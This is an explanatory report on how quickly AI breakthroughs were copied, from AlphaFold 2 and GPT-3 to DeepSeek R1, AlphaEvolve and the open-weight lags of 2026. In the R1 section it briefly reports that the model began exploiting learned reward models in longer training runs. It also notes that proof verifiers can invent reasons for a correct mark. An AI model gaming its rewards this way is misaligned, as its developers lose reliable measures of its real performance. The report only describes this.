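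The same day, a team led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists what the team had learned about AlphaFold 2 from the conference. AlphaFold 2 worked from the raw sequences of related proteins, whereas earlier systems had used statistics computed from those sequences. It used attention, the mechanism at the centre of language models, to relate distant parts of a protein chain. Two parts of the network, one for the sequence and one for the distances between amino acids, passed information back and forth. A final stage adjusted the positions of the atoms directly, and DeepMind trained the whole system together, from sequence to finished shape.

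This was a good outline with most of the details missing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), outsiders did not have the exact architecture, the error measures DeepMind trained against or its training innovations. Baek and colleagues tried many ways of passing information around the network. They first built a version with two tracks, which clearly beat their earlier system. They then added a third track for three-dimensional positions, so that all three could exchange information throughout, whereas AlphaFold 2 handled the three-dimensional part only at the end. Their best model was therefore partly their own invention, and it was in a public test by 15 May 2021, about five and a half months after the conference.

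RoseTTAFold was still clearly less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, Epoch AI read scores of 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2 off a chart in the paper. Baek and colleagues suggest that hardware may explain some of the gap. Limited memory kept them from training on large proteins whole, so they used pieces of 260 amino acids. DeepMind had also used days of computing for some single predictions, whereas RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one GPU once it had found related sequences. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing as training AlphaFold 2.

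Baker's group had finished second at CASP14 and was better prepared than a typical outsider. It already had the data, the software and years of experience with the problem, and mostly lacked DeepMind's recent ideas. A laboratory new to the field would surely have taken longer, even with the same ideas to work from.

A faithful copy took even longer. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes that DeepMind released the trained model but not the training code or data. According to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*, assembling the related sequences needed for training would have taken a newcomer millions of hours of processor time. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) supplied these data and used them to train OpenFold, an open reconstruction, on 44 GPUs. OpenFold averaged 73.8 on proteins from the next CASP, against 74.6 for AlphaFold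 2, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers still used DeepMind's released weights to produce some of the training examples, because training a first model from scratch to produce them would have cost too much.

The long wait for OpenFold is weak evidence that the method was hard to copy. Most biologists wanted predicted protein shapes, and they could get them by running DeepMind's model. Only people who wanted to change the system or study how it learned had much reason to retrain it.

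### GPT-3

The lag behind GPT-3 was seven months for DeepMind's Gopher and 23 months for Meta's replica, OPT-175B. The final training runs were only a small part of the cost of GPT-3 and OPT-175B. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated that computing cost OpenAI $49 million and Meta $6 million, including experiments and failed attempts. Meta's core team was also smaller, with 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25.

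For most developers, computing power was the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that an average project to replicate GPT-3 spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% range of 3 to 81 times. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost only about $660,000. Expertise was the second obstacle, and Cottier thinks expertise and computing power could partly replace each other. With a total computing budget of about $2 million, only the best three to seven labs had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3, because there was hardly any room for failed runs. With $10 million, a team of about four people would have been enough, if they had a combined two years of full-time experience training large language models.

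EleutherAI, a research collective, was short of both. It tried to replicate GPT-3 with free use of a cloud company's GPUs, but ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3 was published, no university, small company or government laboratory had built a comparable model without a well-funded AI company as a partner.

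Google and DeepMind already had the means to scale up, and Cottier thinks they lacked only the belief that it was worth doing. This may be slightly oversimplified, because Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models in late 2019, before GPT-3 was public, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". If so, some people at DeepMind already believed in scaling, and GPT-3 helped them get the resources.

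Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have made the discovery in about six months. The range is one to 18 months, which covers both a near-tie and a substantial lead. Cottier also estimates, mainly from how fast training runs had been growing, that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months ahead of expectations. Both estimates suggest that OpenAI's early confidence in scaling put it roughly six months to a year ahead.

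Followers also benefited from work that OpenAI didn't control. Even if a model stays closed, other groups publish datasets, smaller models, software and engineering advice that make it easier to rebuild. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia released software for training large language models, and Meta used it for OPT-175B. A lab can't stop a cascade by keeping its own model secret, because most of the pieces come from other groups.

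By the time of KataGo, the developers copying DeepMind's original Go method were also learning a good deal from one another. Leela Zero's code became the basis for the chess version, and Leela Zero trained partly on games from Facebook's stronger networks. KataGo used Leela Zero's method of starting with a small network and enlarging it, along with an idea from a Go program that Facebook had built before AlphaGo Zero existed.

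Cottier acknowledges that many of the study's estimates could be several times too high or too low, and that all the cases come from one narrow area over about two years. Cottier suggested AlphaGo Zero as a good case for further study, and it supports much of the account, particularly the importance of computing power for groups outside the largest companies.

### Knowledge, computing power and willingness

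Comparing the total delay with the length of the final training run shows how little of the wait was training.

| Follower | Delay after the original became public | Final training run |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 6.5 months | 16 days |
| RoseTTAFold | about 7 months | 4 weeks |
| Gopher | 7 months | 38 days |
| OPT-175B | 23 months | 33 days |

In each case, the training run took up about 5% to 18% of the delay. The rest went on deciding to start, finding people and chips, writing software, running experiments, and preparing results for publication. The share for ELF OpenGo is approximate because it is based on the later, clean run.

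Meta's OPT-175B is the extreme case. Cottier estimates that the whole project took 78 days, and about four months passed between the end of training and publication, so Meta must have started around 16 months after GPT-3 appeared. Meta's total computing bill was $6 million. Waiting made the job cheaper, but a company of Meta's size could have afforded even OpenAI's $49 million. Much of the delay probably came from Meta having other priorities, so it is weak evidence of how fast Meta could have moved if it had thought its survival depended on the result.

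Leela Zero's volunteers wanted to start at once and understood the method within days, but then spent more than a year generating games. Nearly all of their lag came from a shortage of computing power, and some came from bugs. Facebook could supply 2,000 GPUs, so it spent most of its six and a half months on engineering and testing.

Missing knowledge mattered most for AlphaFold 2. Baker's team was willing and experienced, and it trained its final model in four weeks. It spent the remaining months working out how to turn an outline into a working system, which still scored about ten points below AlphaFold 2. Nobody can say how much of that gap came from missing ideas and how much from weaker hardware, because the team never had DeepMind's full method and hardware at the same time.

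In all three fields, followers learned from the original result that the effort could succeed, which would have been hard to learn any other way. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one group has made a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put real effort into it. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that before AlphaGo, experts had expected programs to need at least another ten years to reach grandmaster level at Go. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said it had been far from clear that a self-taught chess program could compete with specialist engines that experts had refined for decades. Such doubts can hold up a capable rival for years, and a single public demonstration removes them.

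Rivals could see these breakthroughs work because DeepMind played public matches and entered a public assessment, and OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3. If a lab used a breakthrough only internally, its rivals would not see it work and might continue to doubt that the approach was worth the money. Cottier's six-month estimate for GPT-3 is the closest thing to a measurement of that situation, but it applies to an idea that several well-funded labs were already approaching. A less obvious idea could stay private for longer.

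These cases probably make copying look easier than it usually is. All three breakthroughs were famous, which attracted imitators, and failed attempts, such as the early efforts to rebuild AlphaGo, leave fewer records. Researchers in two of the three fields also routinely shared their work. Plaat describes game-playing AI as a "sharing-oriented research field", and CASP exists so that groups can compare methods. Developers of commercial language models have no such tradition, and in 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the leading ones would publish less from then on.

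## How fast did reasoning training and verifier-driven search spread?

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and gave its rivals much less to work from than DeepMind had given Go programmers. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included charts and sample answers but no paper, code or weights. Rivals still had their own reasoning models within about ten weeks. Within a little over four months, DeepSeek had matched o1 in mathematics and published an account of its method.

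### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason through a problem before answering. It also published two charts from which rivals could learn that more training and more time per answer both helped. The model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for this training, and it also rose as the model took longer on each answer.

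OpenAI's scores showed how much there was to gain from reasoning training and search. On the 2024 AIME, its earlier model GPT-4o solved about 9% of problems on the first attempt, o1-preview solved 45%, and the still-unreleased full o1 solved 74%. When OpenAI drew 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, o1 reached 93%.

OpenAI did not disclose what it had rewarded, which problems it had trained on, how big the model was or how much computing power it had used. It also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary. It gave several reasons, including competitive advantage and wanting to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* explains the competitive reason by noting that a fairly small number of worked examples from a reasoning model is enough to turn an ordinary base model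 into a competent reasoner.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, Alibaba followed about a week later, and Google did so in December. These labs had probably already started related work, since *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think by the middle of 2024. A newcomer would therefore probably have needed more than the ten weeks between OpenAI's release and DeepSeek's. But that gap also understates how long OpenAI had the method to itself, because Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023.

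### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper. Its training began with R1-Zero, the experimental model that wrote 16 answers to each question. Once the algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has worked out each answer's advantage over the rest of its group, it adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

value of an answer = the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (limited ratio × advantage) − β × drift

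The ratio is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The limited ratio is the same number restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model.

With 4 right answers out of 16, as before, the advantage is +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Let ε be 0.2 and ignore the drift penalty. If an update makes a right answer 1.1 times as likely, its value is 1.1 × 1.73 = 1.90, and making the answer even more likely would raise that value. At 1.3 times, the value would be 2.25, but it is capped at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so increasing the likelihood further gains nothing. Similarly, once a wrong answer is less than 0.8 times as likely as before, its value stays at −0.46. These limits stop one small batch of answers from changing the model too much.

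In the first reasoning stage of R1's training, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so an answer could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a low ε discards much of what the model could learn, while a high ε can make training unstable.

The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing power. DeepSeek found that PPO did much worse than GRPO with the default setting in most open-source software, but nearly as well after careful tuning. A lab copying the method could therefore have used PPO instead, but it would have needed more memory, computing power and tuning.

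R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of an answer. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages, which Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* also sets out:

1. Cold start. DeepSeek collected thousands of correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained the base model on them.
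2. Reasoning training. It ran GRPO again, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. Rejection sampling. It generated several answers to each of a large set of questions, kept only the correct ones, and trained the base model on about 600,000 of these plus 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation.
4. Final reinforcement learning. It combined the rule-based rewards with learned models of what people find helpful and safe. It used the learned rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer runs.

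DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After the cold start | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After reasoning training | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After rejection sampling | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The four stages made the model much more pleasant to use than R1-Zero but barely better at competition mathematics.

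The final R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1, and the two were almost level in competitive programming. OpenAI's model was well ahead on a test of factual recall, with 47.0% to R1's 30.1%. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek quoted both scores, and o1 scored higher on six. By the time DeepSeek caught up with o1, OpenAI had announced a better model, o3, which used about ten times as much computing power for reasoning training.

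### What R1 cost

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and, very speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little computing power after pretraining. If both estimates are roughly right, DeepSeek matched o1's performance in mathematics with about a tenth of the computing power.

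Most of the computing power used to train R1 went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and roughly $5.3 million of chip time. Epoch AI estimated that the main reinforcement learning run took 6 × 10²³ operations, or about $1 million. That estimate assumed 65,536 answers per training step, a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work. A longer version of the R1 paper, published later in 2025, gives the number as 512. That makes about 5.3 million answers over the whole run, compared with the more than 500 million implied by the estimate. Longer answers would make up some of the difference, but the run probably used far less computing power than Epoch AI thought. DeepSeek puts the run's cost at $202,000 and the cost of all the reasoning training at $294,000, excluding earlier experiments.

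So the new step was cheap for anyone who already had a good base model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o to a new kind of training that did not need much more computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to scale it up to hundreds of millions and billions. A lab copying the method in early 2025 needed less than a million dollars of extra chip time. Matching a billion-dollar training stage would be much harder, even with a complete description of the method.

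### Rebuilding R1 from the paper

DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data or code, and the first version of the paper left out several settings, including the number of answers sampled per question. Other groups started to fill these gaps almost immediately.

Four days after the release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, posted TinyZero. It used the same kind of training to teach a 3-billion-parameter model the number game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try a combination, check it and try another, and the run cost less than $30. A half-billion-parameter model learned only to guess. TinyZero reproduced the most surprising effect in the paper, but only in one game whose answers are very easy to check.

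The next day, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported a broader result. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 mathematics problems roughly doubled the model's AIME score to 33%, still less than half of R1-Zero's score. The group used PPO, which supports DeepSeek's finding that GRPO was convenient but not essential.

*DAPO* (2025), by Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the best measure of what the R1 paper left out. DeepSeek had reported that its method took an open base model with 32 billion parameters to 47% on AIME. When Yu and colleagues applied plain GRPO to the same base model, they got 30%. By March 2025 their changes had raised the score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. One of the most valuable changes was skipping questions that the model always or never answered correctly, which raised the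 score from 42% to 50%. Different training problems may account for part of the original 17-point shortfall. Even if all of it came from missing details, an outside team recovered them in two months.

Yu and colleagues released their code and data, so later groups didn't have to produce their own. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopts their version of the algorithm, drops the drift penalty to encourage exploration, and leaves out DeepSeek's reward for correct formatting. Others applied the method outside mathematics. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO to train a model to repair software by comparing its repairs with those programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of a standard set of real software problems. Huan Sun, an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), thought R1 might have inspired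 almost all of that year's research on reinforcement learning for language models.

Some of the small reproductions are less impressive than they look. Many used Alibaba's Qwen models, and *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, found that training with random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other developers. Much of the gain in the Qwen experiments may have come from bringing out habits the model learned in pretraining, so a rising score does not prove that a group has reproduced everything that made R1 work.

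### How much was already public

DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before o1-preview came out. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the algorithm raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. This was a useful gain, but it hardly suggested that the same algorithm would soon take a model from 16% to 78% on AIME. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a much larger and far stronger base model, replaced the learned judge with a simple rule that checked only the final answers, and let the model write at great length.

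Epoch AI concludes that DeepSeek developed most of R1's components during 2024 and that the hardest part was building a base model as good and cheap as V3. Reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model, because a weak one gets so few answers right that there is little to reward. The four-month lag is therefore how long a well-prepared lab took to add one step. A lab without a strong base model would have had to build one first.

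It is hard to say how much o1 itself helped, since DeepSeek might have tried longer training with simple rewards anyway. Another Chinese lab, Moonshot, released a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. Moonshot had used a similar recipe, with reinforcement learning on long answers and none of the elaborate search methods that many researchers had expected o1 to use. Two labs converging on the same simple approach suggests that it was fairly easy to find once OpenAI had shown that some such method worked. Both labs may also have benefited from OpenAI models' answers, which were by then all over the web. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's pretraining data contained many of these answers, though it says it did not add any on purpose.

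### AlphaEvolve and its copies

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, spread even faster than reasoning training. A user gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a function that scores the result. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a program from its database to serve as the parent, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
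2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a language model proposes a change to the parent.
3. Evaluators run the changed program. They can start with cheap tests, so that a hopeless program doesn't waste much computing time.
4. The system stores the new program with its score. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a mediocre program sometimes contains an idea that leads to a better one later.

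One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best earlier sum was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found 2.635.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025 with a detailed paper but no code. Six days later Asankhaya Sharma, an independent developer, released an open version called OpenEvolve, which scored 2.634 on the circle problem, within 0.04% of AlphaEvolve's result. In September the Tokyo company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result after trying only about 150 programs. It saved computation by rejecting proposals too similar to programs it already had and by learning which language model to use. Like KataGo in Go, ShinkaEvolve was a late copy that needed much less computing power than earlier systems.

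Six days is a very short method lag, and there are two good explanations for it. First, DeepMind had published the basic loop in December 2023 with an earlier system called FunSearch, so AlphaEvolve was a more powerful version of a known idea. Second, the expensive component was the language model, and Sharma could pay to use commercial ones, including Google's. The volunteers who rebuilt AlphaGo Zero had to spend more than a year training their own network.

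Circle packing is also easy to copy because anyone can check the answer. Google used AlphaEvolve on its data centres, its chips and the code that trains its models, and an outsider would need Google's internal software to score candidate solutions for those jobs. A good verifier for a valuable problem can therefore be harder to copy than the search loop that uses it.

### Mathematical proof

R1's training left out mathematical proofs because DeepSeek had no reliable way to check them. A rule can check a final number by comparing it with the right answer, but checking a proof's conclusion isn't enough, because a bad argument can reach a true conclusion.

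One solution is to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did. AlphaProof searched for proofs of a very large set of problems translated into Lean and trained on the proofs that passed, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, which was a silver-medal score. However, people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took days.

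A year later, two labs reached gold-medal level in ordinary language. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025 and Google DeepMind on 21 July. Both systems solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit. The competition's judges marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem rather than a made-up one, and that OpenAI did not expect to put the underlying improvements into commercial products for several months.

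Neither lab explained its method in enough detail to copy. Within days, however, two academics, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, reported that they could get Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, to solve the same five problems by having it write a solution, look for errors and revise repeatedly. Their result is weaker than the labs' because they gave the model brief hints on two problems and already knew that an AI could solve all five. But it does suggest that a good part of the ability to solve these problems came from checking and revising.

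DeepSeek matched the gold-level score with an open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, on 27 November 2025. The accompanying paper describes how it trained a model to judge proofs:

1. DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and give it 0, ½ or 1, using marks from human experts as the standard.
2. It trained a second judge to check whether the listed faults were real, because a verifier can give the right mark while inventing the reasons.
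3. It trained a proof-writing model with the verifier's marks as the reward. The model also had to assess its own proof, and earned more for admitting a fault than for claiming that a bad proof was good.
4. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each one and used the combined verdicts to train a better verifier.

The model solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. With a lot of computing power per problem, it also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for American undergraduates.

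The capability lag was about four months, close to the lag between o1-preview and R1. The method lag is impossible to calculate because OpenAI and Google have not revealed whether they did anything similar. DeepSeek may have rediscovered their approach or found a different one that works equally well, but the distinction matters little to a rival trying to catch up.

### Self-play for language models

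Training with a verifier still requires suitable problems, and as models improve, it becomes harder to find ones that are neither too easy nor impossible. Self-play could remove this limit if a model could write useful problems for itself.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, describes a simple version. One model alternates between setting short programming puzzles and solving them, and a computer runs the code to check both the puzzle and the answer. The reward for setting a puzzle depends on how often the solver succeeds:

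puzzle-setter's reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if none succeed

A puzzle that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts earns a reward of 0.75, and one it always solves earns nothing. The model is therefore rewarded most for setting hard but solvable puzzles, and these become harder as it improves. It trained without outside problems and did as well on mathematics and coding tests as similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples.

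Other groups soon tried variations. In *SPIRAL* (2025), language models played simple games such as poker against copies of themselves and also improved at mathematics. In December 2025, researchers at Meta applied the idea to real software: a model planted bugs in existing programs and then learned to fix them. All of these projects started from capable pretrained models, so they relied on human data much more than AlphaGo Zero did. They also show only how fast the idea spread among groups that publish. A frontier lab could have used self-play earlier, or at a far larger scale, without outsiders knowing.

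### Two labs, one discovery

Several times in 2026, leading labs announced the same or similar results almost simultaneously. The most striking case concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had believed for more than 25 years. It is about 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of determining whether a long list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

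OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had proved this false. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes an algorithm that counts all the solutions to such a puzzle. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives its running time for n variables as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any true exponential. Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours later. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the two proofs were nearly identical and that both companies dated theirs to 16 October. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, was shocked that it all happened on the same day.

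If the dates are right, Anthropic can't have copied OpenAI's announcement. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* adds that OpenAI had checked its proof in Lean by 17 October, so it kept the result private for more than a week. Word could have leaked in that time. Both dates also come from the companies themselves, and Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not when somebody found it or what they had heard beforehand.

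Still, there are good reasons to expect this kind of coincidence between labs of similar ability. Their models learn from the same published mathematics, and their researchers are likely to try them on the same famous problems. People may also have neglected approaches that models from several labs could try. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom on an old conjecture of Paul Erdős that an OpenAI model had disproved. Mathematicians had mostly assumed the conjecture was true and tried to prove it, while the model persisted with approaches that a person might have dismissed. Most computer scientists likewise believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* names a long-standing sceptic, Ryan Williams, who felt vindicated.

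The exact match of dates is less remarkable than it seems. If two labs each solve the same problem on a random day within the same 60 days, the chance that the dates match is 1 in 60. If they both solve 20 such problems, the chance of at least one match is about 28%. The labs were solving many problems. OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October alone.

A shared tool can produce the same effect. Earlier in the year, two teams solved an open problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that neither team knew about the other, but both had heard the problem raised at the same talk that month. According to Scientific American, both also credited the same new OpenAI model with the core ideas. Their work was therefore hardly independent, even though neither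 copied the other and, as The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* notes, they took different approaches.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is closer to copying. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. The company put about 10,000 AI agents on the remaining problems and spent millions of dollars.

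Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the proof, but accepted that the proof used a similar method and that OpenAI's model had developed it over the previous weekend. By OpenAI's own account, a rumour of success was enough to prompt a huge effort that produced a result within about a week. Whether OpenAI learned anything more specific is still in dispute.

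On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies chose the date together, so it is very weak evidence that they made the discoveries at about the same time. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the two models found the same weakness, or which found one first. Both companies had been doing related work for months. Willison (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had just used Claude to find other cryptographic weaknesses, for about $100,000, days before OpenAI published ten new mathematical proofs.

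If Anthropic's model really found the 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October without help, OpenAI would have gained no lead by hiding its own proof. But two labs can train equally capable models in different ways, and these results give outsiders almost no information about which methods either lab used.

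## How far behind are followers now?

Outsiders can test a lab's latest model without knowing how the lab trained it, so nearly all current figures are capability lags. Most compare open-weight models with closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. The best open-weight models come from Chinese labs, and in 2026 most estimates put them four to ten months behind.

### Calculating a lag

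To calculate a capability lag, take the follower's score, find the date when any model first did at least as well, and count the time in between. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results from at least four benchmarks to get a score. In the scores that Epoch AI was using in July 2026, these models had set the most recent records:

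| Release date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.4 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |

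Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.4, above GPT-5 Pro but below Gemini 3 Pro. The frontier first passed this level with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. Counting from the release of GPT-5 Pro, the last record-holder that Kimi K2.6 beat, would give a lag of more than six months.

The gap in points can move differently from the lag in time. On its release day, Kimi K2.6 was 6.5 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 9.9 points while the lag grew by only three days. On 16 June another Chinese lab, Z.ai (Zhipu), released GLM-5.2, which scored 152.7 and cut the gap to 8.6 points. But open-weight models had fallen two months further behind in about eight weeks, because GLM-5.2 still hadn't reached the level of Gemini 3 Pro, which was by then seven months old.

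Percentages are a worse measure of how far behind followers are. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the lowest on record. Yet when Kimi K2.6 came out, it was only about 4% below GPT-5.4 Pro but five months behind. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary for an index like Epoch AI's.

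All these lags are measured backwards, so a five-month lag means that followers now have what the frontier had five months ago. They could take much longer than five months to reach today's frontier, particularly if the leader has just made an unusually big jump.

### Tests of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been behind by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to late May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90% range 7 to 11).

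The four-month figure comes from a lenient rule. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably a bit worse can pass this test. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the frontier model's, the average lag rose to six months.

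Six months is the better estimate of the lag on this index. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro the frontier rose by about 1.3 points a month, so the 8-point gap is about six months of progress. The lenient rule suits someone who wants to be confident that followers are at least four months behind.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind, because it compares an average over nearly three years with one over five months. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. To keep the same lag in months, followers had to speed up almost as much.

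The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag in its own tests, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would mean a lag of 7 to 11 weeks. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, except in mathematics, where it nearly matched the best models. The Decoder warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, but Epoch AI, which has no obvious reason to favour either country, also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5, with a score of 149.7.

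### Public and private tests

DeepSeek's figures may have been higher than CAISI's because labs can train on tasks very similar to those in a public benchmark, and some of the questions may end up in the training data by accident. Both are less likely if the questions are private.

One way to measure the lag is to count the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross a given score threshold, such as 50% or 55%. In spring 2026 this method gave a lag of roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

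Preparation may not explain the whole difference. The two sets cover different subjects, and the private one includes all the benchmarks that focus on general reasoning. Testers who want to keep their questions private also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. Some of the private benchmarks aren't fully private either. OpenAI had access to much of one, which could have made the closed models look better. Still, the gap between the two sets is large, and Epoch AI says its own estimate is probably too short, partly because open-weight models do worse on private tests.

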